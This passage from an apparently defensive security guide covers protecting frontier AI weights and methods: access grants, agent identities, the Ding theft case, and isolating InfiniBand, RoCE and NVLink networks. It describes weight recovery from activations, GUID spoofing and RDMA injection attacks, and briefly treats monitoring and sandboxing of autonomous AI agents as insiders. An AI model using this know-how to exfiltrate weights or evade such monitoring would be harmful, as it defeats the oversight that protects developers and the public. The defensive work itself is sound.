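The language model suggests roles because a large company has far more of them than anyone can remember, and people who can't find the narrow one they need ask for a generic one. A bad suggestion does little harm when approvers examine it. But where a flexible policy requires no further approval, the researcher is the only check, and she has no particular reason to reject a role that is too broad.

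Sending requests to different approvers also keeps the security team from becoming a bottleneck. The team can write the policies and leave individual decisions to people who know the resource. OpenAI didn't say how long grants lasted or how often approvers refused requests, so an outsider can't judge how strict the system was in practice.

### Removing the access that people and programs already have

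A request system controls only new access, and a company that installs one will usually have years of permanent grants already in place. Anthropic made removing such grants part of the hardening effort it began in April 2026, partly because it thought Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. In August it reported, without giving figures, that fewer people and programs had permanent access to the systems where it keeps weights or customers' data.

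Automated accounts deserve at least as much attention as human ones. A nightly backup script or an evaluation pipeline may be able to read every checkpoint in the company. Nobody complains when a program has permissions it doesn't use, and the person who set it up may have left.

An engineer can start by listing every account that can read frontier weights and comparing the list with 90 days of storage logs. If an account read nothing in that time, the engineer should disable its access first and delete it later, because a job that runs once a year probably won't show up in the logs. People who read the weights occasionally can request access when they need it. An automated job can't wait for a person to approve each overnight run, but someone can approve the job once. The scheduler can then grant access each time that exact container image starts and withdraw it when the job ends. Few accounts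 should keep standing access, perhaps the service that loads weights for inference and a sealed emergency account.

### AI agents need accounts of their own

Researchers increasingly hand work to AI agents, which are models that run commands and call other software to complete a task. The easiest way to set one up is to let it use the researcher's own credentials. The agent can then do everything she can, even if it has nothing to do with the task, and its actions appear in the logs as hers. She may also start 50 agents before going home. Anthropic said that its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown the access and monitoring methods designed for traditional users. Thiergart argued in her 2025 talk that companies should treat models as a new type of insider, partly because they may act with more autonomy than insider-threat programmes have had to handle.

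An agent should therefore have its own identity, linked in the records to the person who started it. Its permissions should cover only what the task requires and that person is allowed to do, and they should end when the task ends. An agent may draft an access request, but it shouldn't count as an approver, and it shouldn't inherit access to frontier weights just because its user has it.

The opposite problem can also arise, where a tool has more access than the person using it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may reveal restricted material to unauthorised users. The same overlap rule applies, so the assistant should search only what the person asking may read. This means checking permissions at every search rather than training the assistant on restricted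 documents, which it could then repeat to anyone.

Separate identities are also necessary for monitoring. Under its public safety roadmap, Anthropic plans to keep central records of its critical development work by January 2027 and to use AI to look for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". An analyst can't tell the two apart if an agent's actions appear under its user's name. To contain its most autonomous internal agents, Anthropic uses sandboxes or automated classifiers. In August it was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

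### One request, from submission to expiry

Suppose a researcher wants to study how a frontier model represents uncertainty. For two weeks she needs its activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it processes text. She doesn't need to change the model. A reasonable grant might look like this:

| Part of the grant | Decision |
|---|---|
| Role | Activation reader for one named version of the model, with no shell and no permission to read the weights file |
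| Approvers | The model's owner, and a security engineer from outside the researcher's team |
| Place of execution | The frontier cluster, where a service holds the weights and runs her prompts while her analysis code runs in a separate container on another host |
| Permitted outputs | Charts, statistics and small trained classifiers, up to 1 gigabyte in total; raw activations stay in the cluster |
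| Expiry | 14 days for the role; the cluster deletes the stored activations 30 days later |
| Record | The request and its reason, both approvals, every run with its layers and number of prompts, and every export |

Activations have to stay in the cluster partly because of their size. If a model has 100 layers that each produce 16,384 numbers per token, at two bytes per number, one token yields about 3.3 megabytes of activations, and a million tokens yield 3.3 terabytes. Moving that much data out would look like someone stealing the weights.

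Activations can also reveal the weights. Much of a model's work consists of multiplications of the form *y = Wx*, where *x* is a list of numbers from the previous step, *W* is a matrix of weights and *y* is the result. Someone who records many pairs of *x* and *y* can arrange them as the columns of two matrices, *X* and *Y*. Then *Y = WX*, and if *X* is invertible, *W = YX⁻¹*. For a matrix with 16,384 columns, this takes 16,384 independent inputs, roughly what one long document could supply. Rounding in the chips makes the answer approximate, but more samples improve it. Stored activations should therefore carry the same label as the weights, and the service shouldn't return both *x* and *y* for the same multiplication unless the experiment requires it.

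The model's owner asks whether the researcher needs all 100 layers. The researcher needs ten, which cuts the volume by nine-tenths. On the fourth day her runs start to crash, and she asks for a shell on the host. The service's on-call engineer investigates instead, under a one-hour emergency grant. On the eighth day she wants an agent to continue the analysis overnight. The agent gets an identity that can read her project folder and start analysis jobs but can't export anything.

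Three days before the grant expires, she receives a reminder. If she asks for another week, the request goes back to the same two approvers, who can see how much data she has collected and exported. Approving it should take a few minutes. If the first request took more than a working day, the company has too few approvers.

### Why protecting weights does not protect methods

The researcher in this example can't take the model, but she can leave with everything she has learned about building one. RAND calls techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems "algorithmic insights." It reports that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, which a thief can use immediately, a stolen method requires chips, data and skilled engineers, but the thief can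 apply it to every later model.

Weights can stay on servers and off laptops, which rules out many kinds of theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think nobody can fully isolate methods this way, because they exist in source code, documents, messages and people's heads. They also found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how hard it is to steal. For example, the attention mechanism, which most current language models use, is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

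The researchers held a workshop in May 2025 with 20 experts, half of whom took part remotely and in their own time. They list 44 attack vectors in nine categories, most of which come from RAND's earlier work on model weights. The six new ones include questioning employees in casual conversation, recruiting former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts considered several vectors, such as leaked credentials, misconfigured systems and former staff, feasible even for amateurs. They worried most about human intelligence, which includes bribery, planted job candidates and people who talk too much.

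RAND's five security levels for insights match the attacker classes it uses for model weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table gives examples of measures that affect researchers' access.

| Insight level | Measures added at that level |
|---|---|
| 1 | Private internal AI systems for testing; intrusion detection |
| 2 | Role-based access; teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
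| 3 | Privileged access only when needed; formal compartments; controls on copying text and capturing screens |
| 4 | Two people present for the most sensitive material; networks without outside connections; cryptographic separation between compartments |
| 5 | Nobody works in more than one top compartment; no remote work on protected methods; vetted staff |

A company may choose different levels for the two assets, for example level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. RAND doesn't recommend a level or decide which methods deserve protection. The levels are based on expert judgement because nobody has tested them against real attackers.

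Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, took information about technical methods, not model weights. According to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one training machine. During that period he was discussing a senior job with one Chinese technology company and founding another.

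Ding copied text from internal documents into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* quotes the indictment as saying that this "helped Ding evade immediate detection by Google". The PDFs were new files, so software that tracked the originals might well have missed them.

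A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge let the trade-secret convictions stand but threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months didn't reflect the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding is appealing, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities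 over trade secret theft*.

The defence's arguments at Ding's trial are more useful to a security engineer than the verdict. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyers said more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue. Some carried no confidentiality notice, and the lawyers claimed that nobody seemed to understand Google's labelling system. They argued that the documents therefore weren't trade secrets, and the jury disagreed. Still, if the figure is even roughly right, Ding needed no special access to open many of those documents.

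Requiring two approvals for access to weights storage would have made no difference to this theft. A bandwidth cap designed to catch terabytes would not have helped either, because 2,000 pages of PDF take up far less space than that. A default block on outbound traffic helps only if it covers laptops and distinguishes an employee's personal cloud account from the company's. RAND's level 3 measures are more relevant, especially software that detects unusual employee behaviour and controls on copying text. Narrower access to the documents would also have helped, but it would have made work somewhat harder for the thousands of engineers who read them for legitimate reasons.

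### How far isolation can go

RAND's researchers conclude that compartments, which restrict each body of knowledge to a named group, are the main defence for methods. The SL5 draft's sealed enclaves for weights isolate a file and the machines that use it, but compartments also restrict what colleagues may discuss. Thiergart thinks the extreme compartmentalisation common in US government programmes "would incur prohibitive productivity costs" in the AI industry. She adds that government security clearances take too long, and that AI companies employ many foreign researchers whom they can't easily replace.

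Her estimate comes from conversations with companies, and she offered no measurement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a reason to take it seriously. AI researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas, which level 5 forbids for the most sensitive compartments. Their experts largely agreed that defending against capable states requires strong, expensive measures, but disagreed about whether the protection is worth the cost. That depends on the value of the particular method.

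Anthropic has tried to find out what isolation would cost. In May 2026 it wrote in its roadmap that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It moved the deadline for the project's first phase from May to the end of September so that the same people could work on more general security improvements.

On 19 October the company reported that it had run workloads in a prototype of how its key workflows and infrastructure would look under extreme security. It said it had also examined which systems would take longest to change before it could work without outside connections, listed the controls it would need, and begun introducing them in its ordinary environments.

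The prototype shows that some workloads can run under such conditions. It doesn't settle the doubt Anthropic expressed in May, because the company published no productivity figures and mostly left physical security aside. Anthropic plans to move inference systems into isolated environments soon. Isolating inference before research seems sensible, since an inference service's work is more repetitive than a researcher's. Until someone publishes measurements from researchers at work, Thiergart's view remains a reasonable default for research. A company can still compartmentalise one or two especially valuable methods without dividing up the whole organisation.

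### When researchers work around the rules

Researchers with a deadline will bypass controls that take too long, and the workaround is usually less safe than the access they asked for. Three signs of these workarounds are fairly easy to find.

People share accounts when one person has access and her colleagues don't. A shared account appears in the logs as one identity active on several machines at once, or around the clock. A researcher running agents under her own name produces the same pattern, which is another reason to give agents separate identities.

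People copy checkpoints when they expect to lose access or when the official copy is slow to reach. For example, someone with a two-week grant saves the model to a team folder, and it remains there after the grant expires. RAND's list of attack vectors includes less secure copies of sensitive data. A regular scan for very large files outside approved storage will find most of these copies. The scan should check size as well as checksums, because a copy in a different format has a different checksum.

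Permanent exceptions are harder to spot because each one has a ticket and a signature. A temporary grant that someone has renewed six times is standing access, so the engineer should count renewals per grant. The engineer should also measure how long approvers take. Researchers are probably already looking for alternatives if the median is two days, and approvers are probably not reading the requests if it is 20 seconds.

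When researchers make unauthorized copies of a checkpoint, asking what they were trying to do is more useful than punishing them, which mostly teaches them to hide the next copy better. If five researchers copied the same checkpoint to compare it with their own models, the inference service probably needs a comparison function. If everyone renews a two-week access grant for a six-week project, the grant should last six weeks.

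## Separating jobs and tenants on the high-speed network

The permissions and network policies discussed so far take effect in the host's operating system or on the front-end network, but training traffic crosses the back-end network, where neither applies. Suppose a frontier cluster that blocks all outbound traffic shares an InfiniBand network with a development cluster that has looser rules. A malicious library in a frontier job could bypass the frontier cluster's firewall by writing the weights directly into the memory of a development host, where another program could send them to the internet.

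### Why firewalls and inspection miss this traffic

Before an RDMA transfer, a program registers a region of memory with its network card, which issues a key for it. The program then creates a queue pair, the endpoint of an RDMA connection, and exchanges connection numbers, memory addresses and keys with the program at the other end, usually over ordinary TCP. From then on it puts requests directly into the card's queue, and the two cards move the data. Xing and Hsu, who worked on Bedrock, a security system for RDMA networks, point out that only control operations, such as opening and closing a connection, need software on the processor.

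A host firewall filters packets as they pass through the kernel, so it can't filter RDMA traffic, which bypasses the kernel. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), a paper on programmable network cards, lists this bypassing of the operating system's access controls among RDMA's basic security problems.

Inspecting traffic in transit is hardly more practical. At 400 Gbit/s, one card moves 50 gigabytes a second, so it can copy 2 terabytes of weights in 40 seconds, and a server with eight such cards can do it in five. Inspection appliances for a cluster of 2,000 such servers would have to keep up with 16,000 cards, which can together send 6.4 million gigabits a second. The appliances would also add delay, and the whole job waits for the slowest exchange. An appliance that holds each packet for 10 microseconds adds as much delay as 20 switches if each switch adds 500 nanoseconds.

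That leaves the network card and the switch port it plugs into. Both can check at full speed which machines are exchanging packets, but neither can distinguish stolen weights from ordinary training traffic.

### What RoCE keeps from Ethernet

The current version of RoCE puts each RDMA message inside an ordinary IP packet addressed to UDP port 4791, so switches can apply the virtual networks and filters that cloud engineers already use. On its RoCE clusters, Oracle also uses 802.1X, a standard that keeps a switch port closed until the attached machine authenticates. The port then gets the settings for the cluster to which Oracle's control plane has assigned that machine. The authentication servers are outside the back-end network, and the isolation doesn't depend on software on the customer's machine.

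802.1X authenticates a machine when it connects, but it doesn't authenticate each packet afterwards. A user with root can still impersonate another machine by changing the host's IP address, so the switch should also drop packets whose source address isn't assigned to the port they arrive on.

InfiniBand has no such admission step, and Oracle's engineers found little public guidance on securing it against hostile users. They had to work through undocumented details with their hardware supplier and join the InfiniBand Trade Association to read the specifications. Security teams usually arrive after the network has been bought, but a team that can still choose, and that expects users to have root access, will probably find RoCE easier to secure, if only because more people know how to do it.

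### InfiniBand's keys are access tokens

InfiniBand relies on several kinds of key, which NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand* describes as access tokens that are not used in cryptographic operations. Each key is a number that the receiver compares with the one it expects.

| Key | Length | What the check decides |
|---|---|---|
| Management key (M_Key) | 64 bits | Whether a request may change a device's network configuration |
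| Partition key (P_Key) | 16 bits | Whether two machines belong to the same group |
| Queue key (Q_Key) | 32 bits | Whether a sender may use an endpoint that accepts messages without a connection |
| Memory keys (L_Key and R_Key) | 32 bits each | Whether a program may use a region of memory, locally (L) or from another machine (R) |

These checks are fast, but Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues call the protection weak because an eavesdropper can read the tokens in the messages and alter packets in transit. Remote memory keys are the most sensitive tokens for a training job. Anyone with a valid key and the matching address can read or write that memory without further authentication, according to *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025). The card does check that the request arrives on a connection in the right protection domain, which is a set of connections and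 memory regions the program has grouped together. This check gives little benefit if the program puts everything into one domain.

The protection that management keys provide depends on how the operator configures them. At protection level 0, a device answers a certain read request by sending back its management key, so anyone who sends that request can get the key. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* recommends level 2, at which the device ignores every request that lacks the right key.

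### A partition key in numbers

The lower 15 bits of a partition key identify the partition, which gives 32,768 possible values. The top bit is 1 for a full member and 0 for a limited one. Two machines can communicate if the lower 15 bits of their keys match and at least one of them is a full member, so two limited members of the same partition can't communicate.

Suppose job A uses partition 0x0011 and job B uses partition 0x0012. Each job's hosts are full members of its partition, so their keys have the top bit set, which gives 0x8011 for job A and 0x8012 for job B. Both jobs also use a storage server, which is a full member of partition 0x0020 (key 0x8020), while the jobs' hosts are limited members (key 0x0020). Every InfiniBand network also has a default partition, 0x7FFF, through which the subnet manager reaches the other devices. The subnet manager is a full member (key 0xFFFF), and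 the hosts are limited members (key 0x7FFF).

| Machines | Keys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two hosts of job A | 0x8011, 0x8011 | Allowed |
| A host of job A and a host of job B | 0x8011, 0x8012 | Blocked, different partitions |
| The same two hosts, through the storage partition | 0x0020, 0x0020 | Blocked, both limited |
| The same two hosts, through the default partition | 0x7FFF, 0x7FFF | Blocked, both limited |
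| A host of either job and the storage server | 0x0020, 0x8020 | Allowed |
| Any host and the subnet manager | 0x7FFF, 0xFFFF | Allowed |

Job partitions don't isolate hosts from each other if the hosts are full members of the default partition, because each host then holds the key 0xFFFF and can reach every other. The first item in NVIDIA's guidelines therefore includes making hosts limited members of the default partition.

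Limited membership won't stop a host from sending data to the storage server. NVIDIA describes limited members in its worked example as able only to receive, but under the rule it gives elsewhere on the same page, they can also send to full members.

An application picks its partition key from a table that the subnet manager has written to the network card, so it can only use partitions its host belongs to. But the table belongs to a network port, not to a process, so two jobs on the same host may both be able to use every entry.

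### How Oracle secures InfiniBand against customers with root

Oracle added InfiniBand to its cloud with NVIDIA's GB200 systems. It rents these systems out as bare metal, so its engineers designed the network on the assumption that a customer with root access could be hostile.

When a customer creates a compute cluster, Oracle's control plane allocates a new partition key. As it hands over each server, it adds the server's network card identifiers to the subnet manager's list for the partition, and it removes them when the customer returns the server. The control plane regularly compares its records with the subnet manager's list. Every server is a full member of its customer's partition and a limited member of the default partition, as in the example above.

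Two devices then enforce the partition. The card's firmware lets the host use only the keys in the card's table, and the card accepts only signed firmware, so a customer can't install a version that skips the check. The switch next to the card checks packets in both directions against its own copy of the permitted keys, so a customer who found a flaw in the card's firmware would still have to get past the switch. If a packet doesn't match, the switch drops it and notifies the subnet manager, which alerts Oracle's staff.

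The subnet manager identifies each card by its GUID, a 64-bit number, and uses it to determine which partitions the card belongs to. Oracle's engineers discovered that a customer with root access can change the GUID. An attacker could copy one from a card in another customer's cluster and try to join that customer's partition. Even in the best case, the subnet manager would detect the duplicate and disable both cards, which would disconnect the other customer's server and stop any training job using it.

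Oracle's solution is a fixed topology file, which describes every link in the network. For each switch port, the file gives the GUID, port number and type of the device that should be at the other end, and whether the link should be active. Oracle records the GUIDs while it tests racks in the factory, so the file doesn't depend on anything a customer's machine reports. If the wrong GUID appears on a port, the subnet manager disables only that port and leaves the genuine card alone. The file includes the device type because, as NVIDIA warns, a compromised card could also pose as a switch. The drawback is that the file must be updated whenever a card is replaced or a cable is moved. Oracle generates it automatically from its inventory.

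Partition checks don't apply to subnet management packets, which the subnet manager uses to configure switches and cards. A customer who could send these packets might reconfigure the network, so each device rejects any change sent without its management key. According to Oracle, most installations use a single key for the whole network. Oracle gives every switch and card its own key and replaces them all daily, so a stolen key works on only one device, for a day at most. Oracle also runs its own subnet manager at the highest priority and requires another secret key for any handover, to stop an impostor from taking over as subnet manager.

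A management key's protection can also lapse. A device that receives a wrong key reports it to the subnet manager and waits for an answer, for 60 seconds under NVIDIA's recommended setting. If no answer comes, the key stops protecting the device so that another subnet manager can take over from one that has failed. An attacker could exploit this by keeping the real subnet manager from answering for that long. Operators can prevent the lapse by setting the wait to zero, which makes it infinite, but recovering from a real failure then becomes harder.

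Oracle uses a feature called the SMP firewall to protect its network even when no subnet manager is running. The card's firmware blocks subnet management packets from the host. Oracle locks this setting with a private key before the customer receives the server.

Hosts still need to send other management packets, for instance to ask for a route to another machine, and a customer could flood the subnet manager with them. Oracle limits the total rate at which the subnet manager's card accepts these packets, as well as each host's rate and burst size. Some queries, such as requests for GUIDs, require another key.

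All of this comes from Oracle, which published no results from attack tests. The design is still a good model because each measure counters a specific attack and NVIDIA documents the same features for its customers. A company that gives its own researchers root on bare metal needs nearly all of these measures. If researchers only run containers, the devices those containers can access matter more. On Linux, ordinary RDMA programs use devices named "uverbs". Devices named "umad", which training containers rarely need, let a program send management packets.

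### What root can and cannot override

NVIDIA describes a root user's powers differently. In *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads*, it says hardware enforces the keys, so "even root access on a compromised server can't override them". NVIDIA also says each device's hard-coded GUID makes spoofing "nearly impossible".

The statement about keys is compatible with what Oracle found. An attacker with root on one server can't make a switch accept a packet with the wrong partition key, and can't rewrite the partition table without the management key. The problem Oracle found is in an earlier step, when the subnet manager decides which keys a card should have. If an attacker changes a card's GUID and the trick works, the subnet manager gives that card the other customer's partition key, and the hardware enforces the wrong assignment.

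The two companies do contradict each other on GUIDs. Oracle is more convincing because it tested the point on its own systems, and NVIDIA's own security guide says that an untrusted card might report a false GUID. The guide recommends the topology file for that reason.

A tenant with root can also change the card's settings unless the operator prevents it. For example, they could turn off the SMP firewall with a one-line command from NVIDIA's guidelines. NVIDIA therefore tells cloud providers to enable Secure Host, which stops the host from changing this setting. NVIDIA's assurance applies to networks with the right protections enabled, so a buyer should ask which ones are active.

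### What ReDMArk found in 2021

The memory keys and connections inside a partition also have weaknesses. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) examined them systematically and found the existing protection insufficient against attackers both in the network and on the machines connected to it. Of its four attacker models, the closest to a bare-metal tenant is an administrator of another machine on the same network, who can change that machine's address and send forged packets but can't read other people's traffic.

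Such an attacker has to guess two 24-bit numbers in each packet, one identifying the connection it belongs to and the other its sequence number. The receiving card drops packets in which either is wrong. If both were random, there would be 2⁴⁸ combinations, about 280 trillion. To read or write memory, the attacker also needs a 32-bit memory key and an address.

The researchers found that many of these numbers were predictable. Cards issued connection numbers in increasing order, so an attacker who opened a connection could guess the numbers of neighbouring connections. Connections started from a fixed sequence number. Memory keys had little randomness, their generators sometimes started from the same state, and different users shared one generator. Memory regions often had consecutive addresses.

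Even a random sequence number offers limited protection at these speeds. In *sRDMA*, a talk on a proposed secure version of RDMA, Taranov (2021) says the widely used ConnectX-5 card can send up to 200 million packets a second. At that rate, an attacker could try all 16.8 million sequence numbers in about 84 milliseconds.

In the code they published with the study, Taranov and Rothenberger list ten vulnerabilities and six attacks. The attacks include injecting packets into someone else's connection, reading or writing memory without permission, forcing a connection into an error state and using up a card's resources. Forcing an error state may be the most practical attack on a training run, because a single broken connection can stop the job.

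The researchers proposed eight mitigations that they considered deployable on the networks of the time. Application developers can apply some of them without new hardware. They can give each client its own protection domain and use "type 2 memory windows", a feature of the standard that ties access to a memory region to one connection. Manufacturers would have to fix the predictable numbers, since the card generates most of them.

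Evidence of what has changed since then is patchy. Some newer cards can encrypt RoCE traffic, and the SMP firewall and topology files make it harder to pose as another machine on InfiniBand. But packets on a standard InfiniBand connection still carry their tokens unencrypted. In 2022, several of the same researchers reported that every card they had tested generated connection numbers in a flawed way. Firmware updates may have fixed this on some cards. An engineer can check a particular card by running the published test programs, which create many connections and memory regions and record the numbers the card assigns.

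### When two jobs share a network card

Partitions separate machines, so they do little to isolate two jobs on the same host. *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) showed that a user without root could inject packets into any RDMA connection on the same network card, including the kernel's own.

The attack works because an RDMA packet contains the connection number of its destination but not of its source. The attacker creates a second endpoint on the same card and sets the victim's partner as its destination. The tested cards didn't check whether another endpoint already used that destination. If the attacker has guessed the sequence number, the partner can't distinguish the attacker's packets from the victim's. Encrypting the traffic between the two machines doesn't help, because the attacker's packets go through the same encrypted channel.

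The researchers also found that an unprivileged user could forge packets that disconnect other machines' RDMA connections. A user with administrator rights could forge congestion signals that slow distant cards. Slowing one card this way could slow a whole training run without an obvious failure.

The disconnection and congestion attacks can reach machines elsewhere on the network, but the injection attack assumes that the attacker and the victim use the same card without virtualization. Kubernetes clusters can be set up this way. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) describes two ways NVIDIA gives containers access to InfiniBand. In one, all containers on the host share the RDMA device. The other uses SR-IOV, a standard that makes one physical card appear as several virtual ones, so that a container can have its own.

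SR-IOV gives better separation, but the virtual cards still share the physical card's small on-chip memory. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) demonstrates attacks in which one container uses up a card's internal resources and slows down the others. *MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeats an earlier attack of this kind on a 100 Gbit/s card. The victim was sending steadily at 91.5 Gbit/s over four connections when a neighbour opened 100 connections and sent 512-byte messages on each. The victim's speed fell to 63 Gbit/s and then to 3.3, at which point the two together were using only about 38 Gbit/s of the link. The neighbour's connections had pushed the victim's out of the card's cache, so the card had to fetch the connection details again for every packet.

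Wang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that SR-IOV doesn't isolate these caches. Their software limits how many connections and memory regions each tenant can create, which reduced the loss in the same kind of attack from 94.5 percent to 0.08 percent. But the software enforces this limit partly inside the tenant's own processes, and they describe it as a way to contain resource use, not a security boundary.

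For training, the simplest solution is never to share a network card between jobs. Large jobs normally take whole servers anyway. On servers with one network card per accelerator, a scheduler can give smaller jobs their own accelerators and the matching network cards, though people and programs with root on the host can still reach all the cards. Sharing makes more sense on development clusters, where the models are worth less and the most likely harm is a temporary slowdown.

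### Encrypting the fabric and what it costs

Encryption protects against attackers that partitions can't stop, such as someone who taps a cable or controls a switch. It is also useful to a company that rents its cluster and doesn't fully trust the provider's network.

The network card has to encrypt RDMA traffic because ordinary encryption software is poorly suited to it. *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026) notes that RDMA transfers bypass both TLS and the kernel's version of IPsec, the standard encryption for internet traffic. An application could encrypt its data before handing it to the card, but the processors at both ends would then have to handle every byte, which is what RDMA avoids. Taranov adds that encrypting in the application doesn't protect against an attacker who records a message and sends it again.

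Some network cards have offered hardware IPsec for RoCE since 2020. IPsec stops a remote administrator from forging packets, but not a user on the same host. According to Taranov, it adds 32 bytes to each packet, which is about 0.8 percent of a 4,096-byte payload and 6 percent of a 512-byte one. It also needs 32 bytes of keys and counters per secure connection, or 320 kilobytes for 10,000 connections. If a card kept all of this data in on-chip memory, it would fill about a sixth of the roughly 2 megabytes that Wang and colleagues report for a common card. The overhead is less of a problem for large training transfers than for services that exchange many small messages.

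IPsec doesn't work on native InfiniBand. Taranov's alternative, sRDMA, would work there and add only 16 bytes to each packet. His team built a research prototype of it on a programmable card with eight processor cores. For now, InfiniBand users who need encryption mostly have to add it at another layer or go without it.

MACsec encrypts Ethernet traffic one link at a time. Each switch normally decrypts the traffic before forwarding it, so a compromised switch can read it. Inavolu and Hasan used MACsec to protect RoCE on a DPU, a network card with its own processors. In their slides, they claim encryption at full line rate but give no measurements. Their design passes data through a buffer on the card and builds the packets in software, so the encryption hardware may well run at full speed while the whole transfer does not.

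Some InfiniBand switches add up numbers from many hosts on the way, which reduces the traffic that training generates. NVIDIA calls this feature SHARP. It doesn't work if the hosts encrypt everything end to end, because the switch can't read the numbers. Packet sizes don't show this loss, so an engineer should include it when measuring the slowdown from encryption.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires traffic between facilities to pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data. Inside an enclave that holds protected weights, hardware must encrypt all data on the links between accelerators. The draft also requires data to leave an accelerator in encrypted form before the host can read it, which would presumably cover what the accelerators send over the back-end network.

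Few operators need all of this today. In a locked building that the company controls, cable tapping is mainly a threat from states and well-placed insiders, and a misconfigured partition is a more likely problem. It makes sense to get the partitions right first, then encrypt links that leave the building. Encryption inside the building is worthwhile when a company has to defend against states or can't trust whoever operates the switches.

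### NVLink inside the rack

InfiniBand controls don't apply to NVLink, so it needs separate attention. NVLink used to connect only the accelerators in one server. In rack-scale systems such as NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, it connects 72 accelerators across 18 servers, each with its own operating system. A program on one server can read and write accelerator memory on another once software has mapped that memory. Two jobs in different InfiniBand partitions could still be connected through NVLink.

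The management software for these racks can divide the accelerators into NVLink partitions, and the NVLink switches then carry no traffic between partitions. A rack normally starts as one partition, so someone has to create the others. Within a partition, a service called IMEX on each host controls which memory the hosts share. Its settings should also follow job boundaries, since two jobs in the same partition rely on software to keep them apart.

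The scheduler has to change the InfiniBand and NVLink partitions together. If it moves a server from job A to job B and updates only the InfiniBand partition, the server's accelerators can still reach job A's memory over NVLink. Giving each rack to a single job or customer is simpler, but it leaves some accelerators idle when a job needs only half a rack.

Allocating whole racks also reduces the risk from side channels. Researchers have shown on servers with several NVLink-connected accelerators that a program can learn about its neighbours by timing its own memory accesses. The accesses take slightly longer when a neighbour uses the same link or cache, and the pattern of delays can reveal what kind of program is running. This reveals far less than a copy of the weights would, but a rival might learn something about a model's structure or training schedule. Two cooperating programs could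 also use the delays to pass small amounts of data across a boundary. A partition that leaves some hardware shared may not stop these leaks.

The SL5 draft lists NVLink and the competing standard UALink among the links that need encryption. NVIDIA advertises NVLink encryption for its Blackwell accelerators when they run in confidential-computing mode, so the encryption may not be active on an ordinary training system. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the threat models for commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks, which would include tapping a link inside a rack.

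### Checking isolation after a build or a repair

A configuration file shows only the intended isolation, so the engineer should also try to break the isolation from a tenant's position. The following procedure requires root access on three spare hosts, two in partition A and one in partition B. On a rented cluster, it also requires the provider's permission, and the provider has to perform the steps that involve the subnet manager. The engineer should finish the procedure before any model weights are on the cluster, because some steps can interrupt traffic.

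1. Confirm that the two hosts in partition A can exchange data over RDMA at the expected speed. Without this test, a broken cable can look like successful isolation.
2. Read the partition table on every host. In the example above, a host in job A should have 0x8011, 0x0020 and 0x7FFF. If 0xFFFF appears on anything but the subnet manager and its standbys, stop and correct it.
3. Try to connect from A to B with an RDMA bandwidth test. Repeat it for every entry in the partition table, because the test program may use only the first one by default. Then check whether any attempt that used a forbidden key raised an alert.
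4. Ask a card for the state of its SMP firewall. On NVIDIA cards, the setting SM_DISABLE should be 1. As root, try to change it to 0, which should fail. Then try to send a subnet management query, and try to start a second subnet manager on the host.
5. Check that each device has its own management key, at protection level 2, and that the keys change on schedule. NVIDIA recommends 24 hours and allows a minimum of 10 minutes. Using the short interval for a trial shows within an hour whether key changes disturb a running job.
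6. Stop the subnet manager and its standbys for longer than the waiting period, and repeat step 4. The hosts should still be unable to send subnet management packets.
7. Give one spare host the GUID of another. Only the port with the false GUID should go down. If both do, the topology file isn't active.
8. Send many permitted management queries from one host while a job starts on others. The job should start normally.
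9. On a RoCE network, replace steps 2 and 4 to 8 with two others. Connect a host that can't authenticate and confirm that its port stays closed, then send packets with a false source address from an admitted host and confirm that the switch drops them.
10. On rack-scale systems, list the NVLink partitions and compare them with the scheduler's records. Then try to map accelerator memory from one partition in another.

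After a repair, the engineer can run a shorter version on the affected host, with steps 1 to 4 and, on rack-scale systems, step 10. A replacement card has a new GUID and may arrive with the SMP firewall off. If nobody has updated the topology file, the subnet manager will not connect the card, and a technician in a hurry may turn off the topology check for the whole network to get one server running. The engineer should therefore confirm that the check is still on. The old card's GUID must also be removed from the topology file and every partition list, or someone who later reconnects that card could get the old job's access.

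## Trusting the firmware and drivers of accelerators and their servers

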